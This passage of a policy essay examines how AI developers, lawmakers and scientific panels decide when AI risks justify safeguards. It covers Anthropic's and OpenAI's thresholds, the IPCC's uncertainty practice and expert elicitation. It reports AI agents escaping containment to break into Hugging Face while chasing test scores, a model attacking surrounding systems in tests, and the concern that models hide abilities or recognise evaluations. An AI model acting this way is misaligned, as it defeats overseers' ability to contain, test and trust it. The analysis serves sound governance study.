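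Anthropic later wrote a better trigger in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. The trigger covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A system meets it if, supposing it tried, it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic then wants the developer to make a strong argument that the sabotage will not happen. The argument can be fairly simple while the risk is "merely plausible", and can rely mostly on what the system cannot do.

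This threshold depends on what a system could do from its position, whatever its aims. People who disagree about whether a model is misaligned can therefore agree that the threshold applies to it. Of the company triggers so far, this one comes closest to requiring a measure because a danger is a real possibility. However, Anthropic presents the strong argument as a recommendation for the whole industry. For itself, it promises to describe the risk in regular reports and says it expects to meet the recommendation.

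### Astra and the Critical threshold for hacking

A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, called Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on August 7, 2026. The night before, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened the security around Astra and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, and said that government agencies and some AI safety organizations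 would test the model.

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control.

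The precaution delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. At first it planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work.

OpenAI settled the question about Astra in 25 days, while the question about Opus 4 was still open after nine months. Much of the difference comes from what researchers can safely test. They can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works. But they can't let novices try to make a dangerous pathogen, so they have to use substitute tasks and argue about what the results mean. A rule-out trigger for hacking may therefore apply for only a few weeks, until researchers have better evidence, whereas one for biological weapons may apply indefinitely.

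The trigger also came somewhat late. OpenAI tightened its controls after Astra had shown what it could do, so some work with the model had taken place under weaker controls. Tests can only reveal an ability that a model already has, so developers have a reason to apply safeguards when they expect a model to approach a threshold. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, having begun to prepare after the launch of Sonnet 3.7.

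OpenAI used this capability trigger to guard against misalignment as well as misuse, because a model that is very good at hacking could do serious harm without anyone asking it to. OpenAI created a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model might also behave this way because it recognized the test.

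The August 7 pause was separate from the one OpenAI made because of the break-in, when it stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. That pause included some of Astra's training, although Astra had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on August 28. The break-in had already done harm, so nobody needed to argue about what a test had failed to rule out.

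### The grey zone

A rule-out trigger takes effect when a developer can no longer make a good case that a risk is low. Karnofsky uses the term *grey zone* for the period between that point and the point when somebody can make a compelling case that the risk is high. He expects this period to last a long time.

When Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, he imagined that a company would cross a single line, early enough to avoid doing much harm but late enough to have strong evidence to show governments. Experience with Opus 4 convinced him that this was a mistake, because Anthropic lost confidence that the risk was low long before it could persuade anyone that the risk was high. The gap between those two points may be widening for some dangers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the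 abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Under Anthropic's older policy, the same kind of doubt could trigger both light and burdensome measures. When the company could not rule out that a model had reached the biological-weapons threshold, it had to add classifiers and security controls. If it could not have ruled out the next thresholds, it would have had to protect its models against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to do that in the time available without pausing development, possibly for years.

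Justifying a long pause takes a much higher probability of danger than justifying a classifier, especially if competitors carry on. A developer might be unable to rule out a danger that has a 2% probability, which could easily justify the classifier but not the pause. The rule-out standard worked well for ASL-3 because the measure was proportionate to the evidence, but the same standard would have produced a disproportionate response one level higher.

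### From if-then commitments to risk reports

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which amounted to an if-then commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It dropped this language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards but turned most of the more demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

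The company now publishes two kinds of document instead. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public, nonbinding goals for security and safety research. A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its employees use, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The new policy also replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold, so Anthropic no longer had to write the affirmative case that it had found hard to avoid.

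Karnofsky argues that a pause by one company would do little good in the grey zone. Other developers would continue, and because nobody could show outsiders that the danger was high, the company would seem to be raising a false alarm. He also thinks the old commitments made it harder to be honest about risk. Anthropic might have had to stop work if it announced that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so it was under enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He felt this pressure himself, but he doesn't believe it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, since people work hard toward these and tend to look for ways around impossible ones.

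Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first viewed the change rather negatively. They still think that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions. They decided that being honest about this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company published in a structured way. They would have liked more commitments that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

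In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy requires nothing of Anthropic before it releases a model. The company promises strong arguments for safety in some circumstances, but it also decides which arguments are strong. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to take an expensive measure or publicly admit that it had not. Mowshowitz also worries that a company with no plan to pause will lose the practical ability to do so. He passes on another critic's point that self-regulation is failing if a developer can't trust itself to measure dangerous capabilities honestly.

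That last point is hard to answer, because Karnofsky's account of the pressure supports it. If people at a company are reluctant to report a danger when a report would have serious consequences for the company, removing those consequences makes their reports more believable but also removes the protection. It would be better to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could also have kept binding triggers for measures between a report and a pause, such as a short delay or a limit on how its own staff use a model. Karnofsky's argument against committing to a long pause applies much less to these measures.

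### A threshold that Anthropic declared met

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect AI that greatly speeds up the development of better AI. The company rewrote the threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledges that it has been difficult to put into practice. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if three conditions hold together: the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of this, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

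The wording mixes two standards. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation is responsible, which is a low standard. But the threshold counts as met only if the company determines that it has been met. Under the old rule, the safeguards applied unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. For this threshold, a doubtful case no longer triggers anything by default.

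METR, an outside reviewer with access to some of the evidence, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also estimated how fast capabilities were improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the estimate as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. That range is too wide to show that the pace had doubled or to rule it out.

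Readers can't check much of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had a weaker basis. It drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic removed nothing.

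On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the assessment was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

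Karnofsky could take this as support, since Anthropic declared a high threshold met before it had proof, and would have found that much harder if a pause had followed automatically. But the announcement came in a share-offering document, and companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose risks. Critics can also reply that the declaration had few automatic consequences. It requires an outside expert to review any Risk Report on such a model if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. It would also require Anthropic to delay its work until it could make a strong case for safety, but only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

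One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to be able, by January 1, 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on October 6 with an automated system. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies achieve more with realistic goals, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

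### What the laws require

A company can rewrite its own policy, so lawmakers have begun to make parts of these policies compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared American state bills with rules abroad and found that they repeatedly require developers to assess their models' risks and to write a safety framework and publish it, often with redactions.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is mainly a disclosure law about catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A risk can meet this definition without proof that the harm will happen, but a bare possibility would not be material. Meeting the definition doesn't trigger any particular safeguard. A large developer must publish a framework with its own thresholds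 and safeguards, follow it, and report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires a developer to stop only if its framework does. Anthropic has written a separate framework to comply with such laws, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act it passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a trigger for a strong measure, though a regulator would probably have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. Before signing the act, the governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. New York now also relies mostly on published frameworks and incident reports.

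The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is close to a rule-out standard, because the developer has to justify going ahead. Developers choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act obliges all providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the code gives them a way to show that they comply. A signatory defines in advance which risks it would accept, with a margin for error, and may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The code's weakness is that each developer proposes its own definition of an acceptable risk.

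The American federal government has acted more forcefully, but with less explanation. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that three states had passed laws on safety frameworks, and that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". California requires companies to publish their triggers but lets them choose the measures. The administration was imposing one of the strongest measures without publishing a trigger at all. Developers can't prepare for a condition they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it consistently.

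### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a law requiring risk measures. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

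Risk assessments alone would add little to what California already requires. The speed limit would go further by making a developer wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests that the law should set this wait at 60 to 90 days. It would apply whether or not anyone found the model dangerous, so developers and regulators would have no threshold to dispute. But developers would also have to wait when a model is harmless, so a fixed delay makes sense only if it is short enough to be worthwhile even when most models turn out to be safe.

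Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version, a 14-day delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delays as a disaster.

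A two-week wait may be too short to learn much. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical capability in Astra to concluding that the model had it. A 14-day wait would have ended before then, while a 60-day wait would have left more than a month to act on the conclusion.

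## The IPCC and other consensus reports

When Anthropic and OpenAI applied their triggers, each company judged for itself what it could not rule out. Governments that share a trigger need a public way to establish which dangers scientists accept as possible. Climate science has the most developed process for this, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own.

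### From outline to approval

The IPCC (2013) adopted its procedures in 1999 and had amended them seven times by 2013. A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline for governments to approve. Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses among the nominees. The authors write a first draft for experts to review and a second for both experts and governments. An older version of the rules, the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, normally gives experts eight weeks for review and never less than six. Governments also comment on a draft of the summary for policymakers before they meet to approve it.

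IPCC reports take many people to produce. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the physical science volume of the 2013 report. The equivalent volume in 2021 received 78,007 review comments.

Review editors check that authors deal with reviewers' comments properly. Under the IPCC's rules (2024), they should also make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific disagreement that remains among experts. However, policymakers can easily overlook an annex.

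Governments go through the summary line by line, usually for about a week, and every sentence needs consensus. Authors attend and can object to wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the much longer chapters without discussing each line. After that, authors may make only minor editorial changes and changes needed to keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary (IPCC, 2024).

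### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out. *Confidence* expresses how well-founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level between very low and very high. *Likelihood* is a probability:

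| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. A "likely range" is judged to have at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. Up to a third of the probability may lie outside the range, so the top of the range is not a worst case.

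A low-confidence finding can still be probable. Suppose the only two studies of an ice sheet use crude models and both project a collapse. That finding might get a low confidence rating, but the true chance of a collapse could be 2% or 60%.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also told authors to give a probability only if they have grounds for one. Otherwise, authors can give a range, an order of magnitude or the direction of a change, and if they can't support even that, they can describe the evidence and the agreement. They should keep low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern" and explain why they included them. The guidance also encourages authors to describe extreme outcomes, because even an unlikely one can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible.

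A low-confidence finding in an IPCC summary is often still a real possibility. The IPCC doubted it but thought policymakers needed to know about it.

Before this guidance, the three working groups behind the IPCC's 2007 report each described uncertainty differently, and the physical scientists relied mainly on likelihood, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017). The physical scientists could therefore say little about a danger whose likelihood they could not estimate.

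### Sea-level rise in 2007 and 2021

The IPCC faced a possible but unproven danger in the polar ice sheets. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, so warm water can melt it from underneath, and once the ice starts to retreat, that may cause further retreat. By 2007 scientists had watched glaciers speed up in both Greenland and Antarctica, but their computer models could not reproduce the acceleration.

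The 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 meters between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099 across six emissions scenarios, and by 0.26 to 0.59 meters in the scenario with the highest emissions. These figures assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at the 1993–2003 rate. The summary said they left out any rapid acceleration "because a basis in published literature is lacking". If the extra flow grew in step with temperature, the upper figures would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 meters. The report said that larger increases could not be excluded, and it gave no upper bound.

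All this appeared below the table, but the largest number in the table was still 0.59 meters. The top figure in the 2001 report had been 0.88 meters, so someone who read only the table might have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

The IPCC handled the same danger differently in 2021. It gave these likely ranges for the rise between 1995–2014 and 2100:

| Emissions scenario | Likely rise by 2100 |
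|---|---|
| Very low (SSP1-1.9) | 0.28–0.55 meters |
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 0.32–0.62 meters |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 0.44–0.76 meters |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 0.63–1.01 meters |

The IPCC's 2021 Summary for Policymakers states that a sea-level rise approaching 2 meters by 2100, and 5 meters by 2150, could not be ruled out under the very high emissions scenario. It gives these figures low confidence and places them outside the likely range. They came partly from a structured survey of ice-sheet experts and partly from a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The summary's sea-level graph shows the possibility as a separate dashed line.

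The 2021 report called such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes. The name is slightly misleading because the definition also covers outcomes whose probability nobody knows. The 2-meter figure depends on very high emissions, which the report considered unlikely given recent changes in the energy industry.

The phrase "cannot be ruled out" often introduces a possibility without supporting detail, but here the IPCC could describe how the ice might collapse, cite evidence for parts of the process, and say how far the sea might rise, by when, and under which emissions. The governments of major oil-exporting countries were among those that approved the sentence. It is one of the clearest official examples of agreement that a danger is possible.

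### Does consensus understate danger?

Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who had worked on IPCC reports, criticized the 2007 projections within months. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), he and three colleagues argued that people who need to agree tend to set aside the uncertainties they can't agree about, leaving a narrow range that looks more certain than it is. The four thought a full account of the uncertainty had become more useful than another show of unity, because governments already accepted that the climate was warming. When models were weak, they wanted IPCC authors to take evidence from theory and past climates as seriously as model results, and to ask experts directly for their judgments.

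In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, argued more broadly that climate scientists lean toward less alarming conclusions, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". They blamed the value scientists place on restraint and skepticism. Scientists associate dramatic claims with bad science, so a researcher who overstates a danger is likely to lose more standing than one who understates it. Besides the ice sheets, they discussed predictions of Arctic ozone loss.

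Susan Solomon and four other scientists who helped write the 2007 report defended it in *Science* in 2008. The report's text partly supports them, because it disclosed the omission and deliberately gave no upper bound. In November 2007, the IPCC had also explicitly warned against treating the upper values as upper bounds, in its synthesis of all three volumes. An assessment of published research also can't easily include unpublished numbers.

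The record of IPCC projections is mixed. In 2012, Stefan Rahmstorf and two colleagues compared earlier projections with measurements. Sea level had risen by about 3.2 millimeters a year, 60% faster than the central projection of 2 millimeters, but temperatures had closely followed the projections. If scientists always preferred the less dramatic answer, both projections should have been too low.

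The IPCC has also overstated risk. In one chapter of its 2007 report, it said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, which had no sound basis. After the error became public, the IPCC asked the world's science academies to review its procedures, and it adopted some of their recommendations in its guidance on uncertainty. The ice-cliff model behind part of the 2-meter figure may also prove too pessimistic. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and found that it was unlikely to collapse through ice-cliff failure this century.

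The charge that the IPCC errs on the side of least drama is most convincing for dangers that scientists can describe but can't yet model, which include many AI dangers. The IPCC's procedure favors published numbers, and few exist for such dangers. The 2021 report shows that a consensus body can correct for this by printing a figure in which it has little confidence.

### What the IPCC leaves to its readers

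The IPCC's principles require its reports to be neutral about policy. The IPCC can summarize research on what delay would cost. In 2022, for example, it reported that most studies found the economic benefits of limiting warming to 2°C to be greater than the costs. But it may not tell a government how much risk to accept or which measure to take, so it never calculates an action threshold.

A port deciding how high to build a sea wall could pay extra now to prepare for a sea level rise of nearly 2 meters. If the extra height costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, it is worth building when the chance of such a rise is above 10%. The IPCC says that the rise will probably be between 0.63 and 1.01 meters under very high emissions, and that nearly 2 meters is possible. It does not say whether the chance of nearly 2 meters is 1% or 15%, so the port cannot tell whether the extra height is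 worth the money.

Some governments have filled this gap themselves. In 2008 a Dutch committee on coastal defense asked a group of scientists for a high-end estimate, and advised the country to prepare for the sea to rise 0.65 to 1.3 meters relative to the land by 2100, counting the sinking of the land. The top of that range was more than twice the largest figure in the IPCC's 2007 table.

Governments had also decided how to treat the unequal consequences of delay, but separately, in the 1992 UN climate convention. Under that treaty, countries should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This resembles Birch's division of labor, in which experts judge what is possible and somebody else decides what to do about it. The division works only if somebody makes that decision deliberately. Readers who treat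 the likely range as the whole answer are deciding to ignore every outcome outside it, without noticing that they have made a choice.

### Bargaining over the summary

Because every line needs consensus, any government can become a *holdout*, a participant whose refusal blocks a result that needs everyone's consent. Some governments have done so openly.

In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the statement that people were changing the climate. The draft had called the human influence "appreciable", and after long argument the delegates settled on "discernible". In Brussels in 2007, China and Saudi Arabia objected to the authors' "very high confidence" that warming was affecting many natural systems. The delegates resolved the dispute by approving the sentence without a confidence level.

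The economist Robert Stavins led the writing of a chapter on international cooperation for the IPCC's 2014 report. He wrote afterward that governments would approve his part of the summary only if it contained nothing that made any of them uncomfortable. Almost 75% of that part was cut, including nearly all of the explanations and examples, though the underlying chapter was left unchanged.

In March 2023 delegates spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the summary's message. EcoWatch is an environmental news site with a point of view, but it drew on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only outlet allowed to watch the negotiations.

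Governments also push in the other direction, often before drafting begins. Small island states campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, governments invited the IPCC to write a special report on that limit. When the report appeared in 2018, it drew worldwide attention to the difference between 1.5 and 2 degrees. A government that wants people to take a danger seriously may gain more by getting it into a report's outline than by arguing over the wording.

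Government review does not usually weaken summaries. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final summaries in 2016 and found that review and approval generally lengthened them, by 17 to 53% in recent reports. In the one summary the study followed throughout, authors made most of the changes before the final meeting began, mainly to improve clarity and rigor. Summaries became shorter when governments could not agree on a politically sensitive subject, as in Stavins's case.

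Governments find it hard to insert a false statement into an IPCC summary, because the authors can object, but fairly easy to remove a true one. If the trigger for AI risk measures depended on a sentence in a similar summary, a government that disliked the measures would only need to block that sentence. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by tying the trigger to the report's chapters, which governments can't edit line by line.

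### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment, has no such vote. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, asked for a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio became its chair. More than 70 experts contributed to the interim version, according to Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and two shorter updates came out that October and November. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

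More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the second edition. The list includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Outside experts reviewed early drafts. The government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then commented on a combined draft. The writers chose which comments to use and had full discretion over the content, so no government or company could block a conclusion by withholding agreement.

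Participants did not have to endorse the report either. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the writers, the advisers or the governments that supported it. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan was one of the senior advisers, but the report does not prove that either of them accepts a particular danger. The summary for policymakers of an IPCC report is stronger evidence of what skeptical governments concede, because those governments had to approve it.

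On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they "could not exclude the possibility" that their models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues are reporting the developers' conclusion and give no probability of their own. They find it hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still stop people. One reason they give for the lack of evidence, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, is that researchers who study AI's help with weapons, or publish what they find, might break national security laws or treaties.

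The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It says that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant ways. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the report also says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

The report describes an *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act in proportion to how severe and likely those risks are. But their summary attaches no probability to either danger and has nothing like the IPCC's scale. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts and with the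 OECD on four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. These forecasts and scenarios cover what AI will be able to do and don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members for three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The members come from every region and serve as individuals, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel's preliminary report (2026), published on July 1, represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

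The panel lists biological misuse among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It accepts that AI is gradually lowering the expertise people need to develop and use biological agents. But it says the extent of the risk is poorly understood, as are the conditions under which someone could deliberately start a pandemic. Its mandate excludes military matters, so it can't assess how AI might help a state's weapons program. Anyone responsible for a trigger for measures against biological weapons would have to get evidence about state programs elsewhere.

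In the preliminary report, the panel warns more strongly about loss of control. It found that the risk grows as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't deal with a system that hides its abilities or intentions. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release about its later brief on the Hugging Face break-in, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own.

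This definition is much broader than the one Bengio and colleagues used in February, although Bengio helped lead both bodies. During the break-in, OpenAI's agents got past the limits meant to contain them, so for a time nobody was reliably constraining them. That arguably fits the UN panel's definition, but it doesn't fit the February one because OpenAI was able to stop the agents. A law that required a measure once scientists found loss of control plausible would have to specify which definition applied.

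The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page that introduces the brief, explains that the panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel also refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This is a sound way to describe a serious possibility, and it is based on an actual incident. Bengio's statement in July that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is weaker. Like his earlier argument about what cannot be ruled out, it carries weight mainly because of the evidence he cited with it, in this case of deceptive AI behavior.

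Experts who assess AI don't always err on the side of least drama. According to the press release, the panel's gravest concern is that current training can lead agents "to adopt goals of their own". In the break-in, the agents were mostly trying to get a better test score. The panel's wording can cover that, since nobody wanted the agents to cheat, but many readers will imagine more ambitious goals. Reporters and politicians often read only the press release, so a standard vocabulary like the IPCC's would be useful in press releases too.

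| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | UN panel, July and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Developers could not exclude that models would help novices; practical obstacles are hard to assess | AI is lowering the expertise needed; the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities, but are improving | The risk grows as AI agents gain freedom to act; stopping one incident does not show that control will last |
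| Probability of catastrophe | None given in the summary | None given |

The two bodies broadly agree, but their agreement should count for less than agreement between independent groups. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites the report in support of several claims.

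Neither body recommends policies, but the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI emphasizes the downsides of waiting more than those of acting too soon. Its *Preliminary Report* page warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. That is a reason to consider acting early, but it doesn't show how large a measure the evidence would justify.

### Keeping up with new models

In May 2017, the IPCC held the scoping meeting for its 2021 volume on physical science, and governments approved the summary in August 2021. A four-year process is tolerable for studying sea level, which rises by a few millimeters a year. The AI bodies work much faster. The second *International AI Safety Report* covered evidence published before December 2025 and came out two months later. The UN panel first met on March 3, 2026, and published its preliminary report four months later. It published the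 brief on the break-in about two months after the attack.

Even this is slow compared with AI development. Since the cutoff for the second edition, Anthropic alone has gone from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's doubts about Astra lasted only 25 days. The statement that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control was five months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It may still have been true under the definition it relied on, but a regulator would have wanted it reassessed. The UN panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027.

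Annual reports are better suited to establishing that a type of danger is a real possibility than to deciding whether a new model has reached a threshold. A finding that a danger is possible can stay valid for years, and lawmakers can use it to decide which dangers need a trigger. Judging a new model requires people who have access to it and can answer within weeks. Short briefs can help when something goes wrong, but the panel had to rely on what the two companies disclosed, METR's investigation and existing research, and it published the brief unedited.

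The AI bodies are faster partly because they don't need government approval, but this also weakens their political legitimacy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to represent a group of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that a body between science and politics needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy to keep its authority. A government that has spent a week approving a summary can't easily claim later that foreigners made up the science. No government has approved the UN panel's findings on loss of control, so any government can still dismiss them as the opinion of the panel's 40 members.

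## Structured expert elicitation

The scientific panels on AI describe dangers without saying how likely they are, so a policymaker can't compare their findings with an action threshold. When no record or model can supply a probability, the remaining source is expert judgment. Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for gathering that judgment, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) calls such methods standard in high-stakes fields.

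### From a question to a combined estimate

Analysts first restate a worry as an event that someone could in principle observe. A usable question specifies the event, its size and a date, such as whether a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people will occur in 2028. "Could AI cause a pandemic?" is too vague, because two people who agree on every fact might still answer it differently.

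If the question is about a quantity, analysts usually ask experts for three percentiles. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces a question about how many millimeters run-off from Greenland would add to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C, with blanks for the 5%, 50% and 95% values. An expert who wrote 10, 100 and 400 would be giving a 5% chance each to the true figure being below 10 and above 400.

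Before the experts answer, the analysts train them to think in percentiles and warn them about common errors. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) list several, including being overconfident, staying too close to the first number heard, and overestimating the chance of an event when there is a good story about how it would happen. The last error is a particular risk for AI, where detailed scenarios are often the main evidence.

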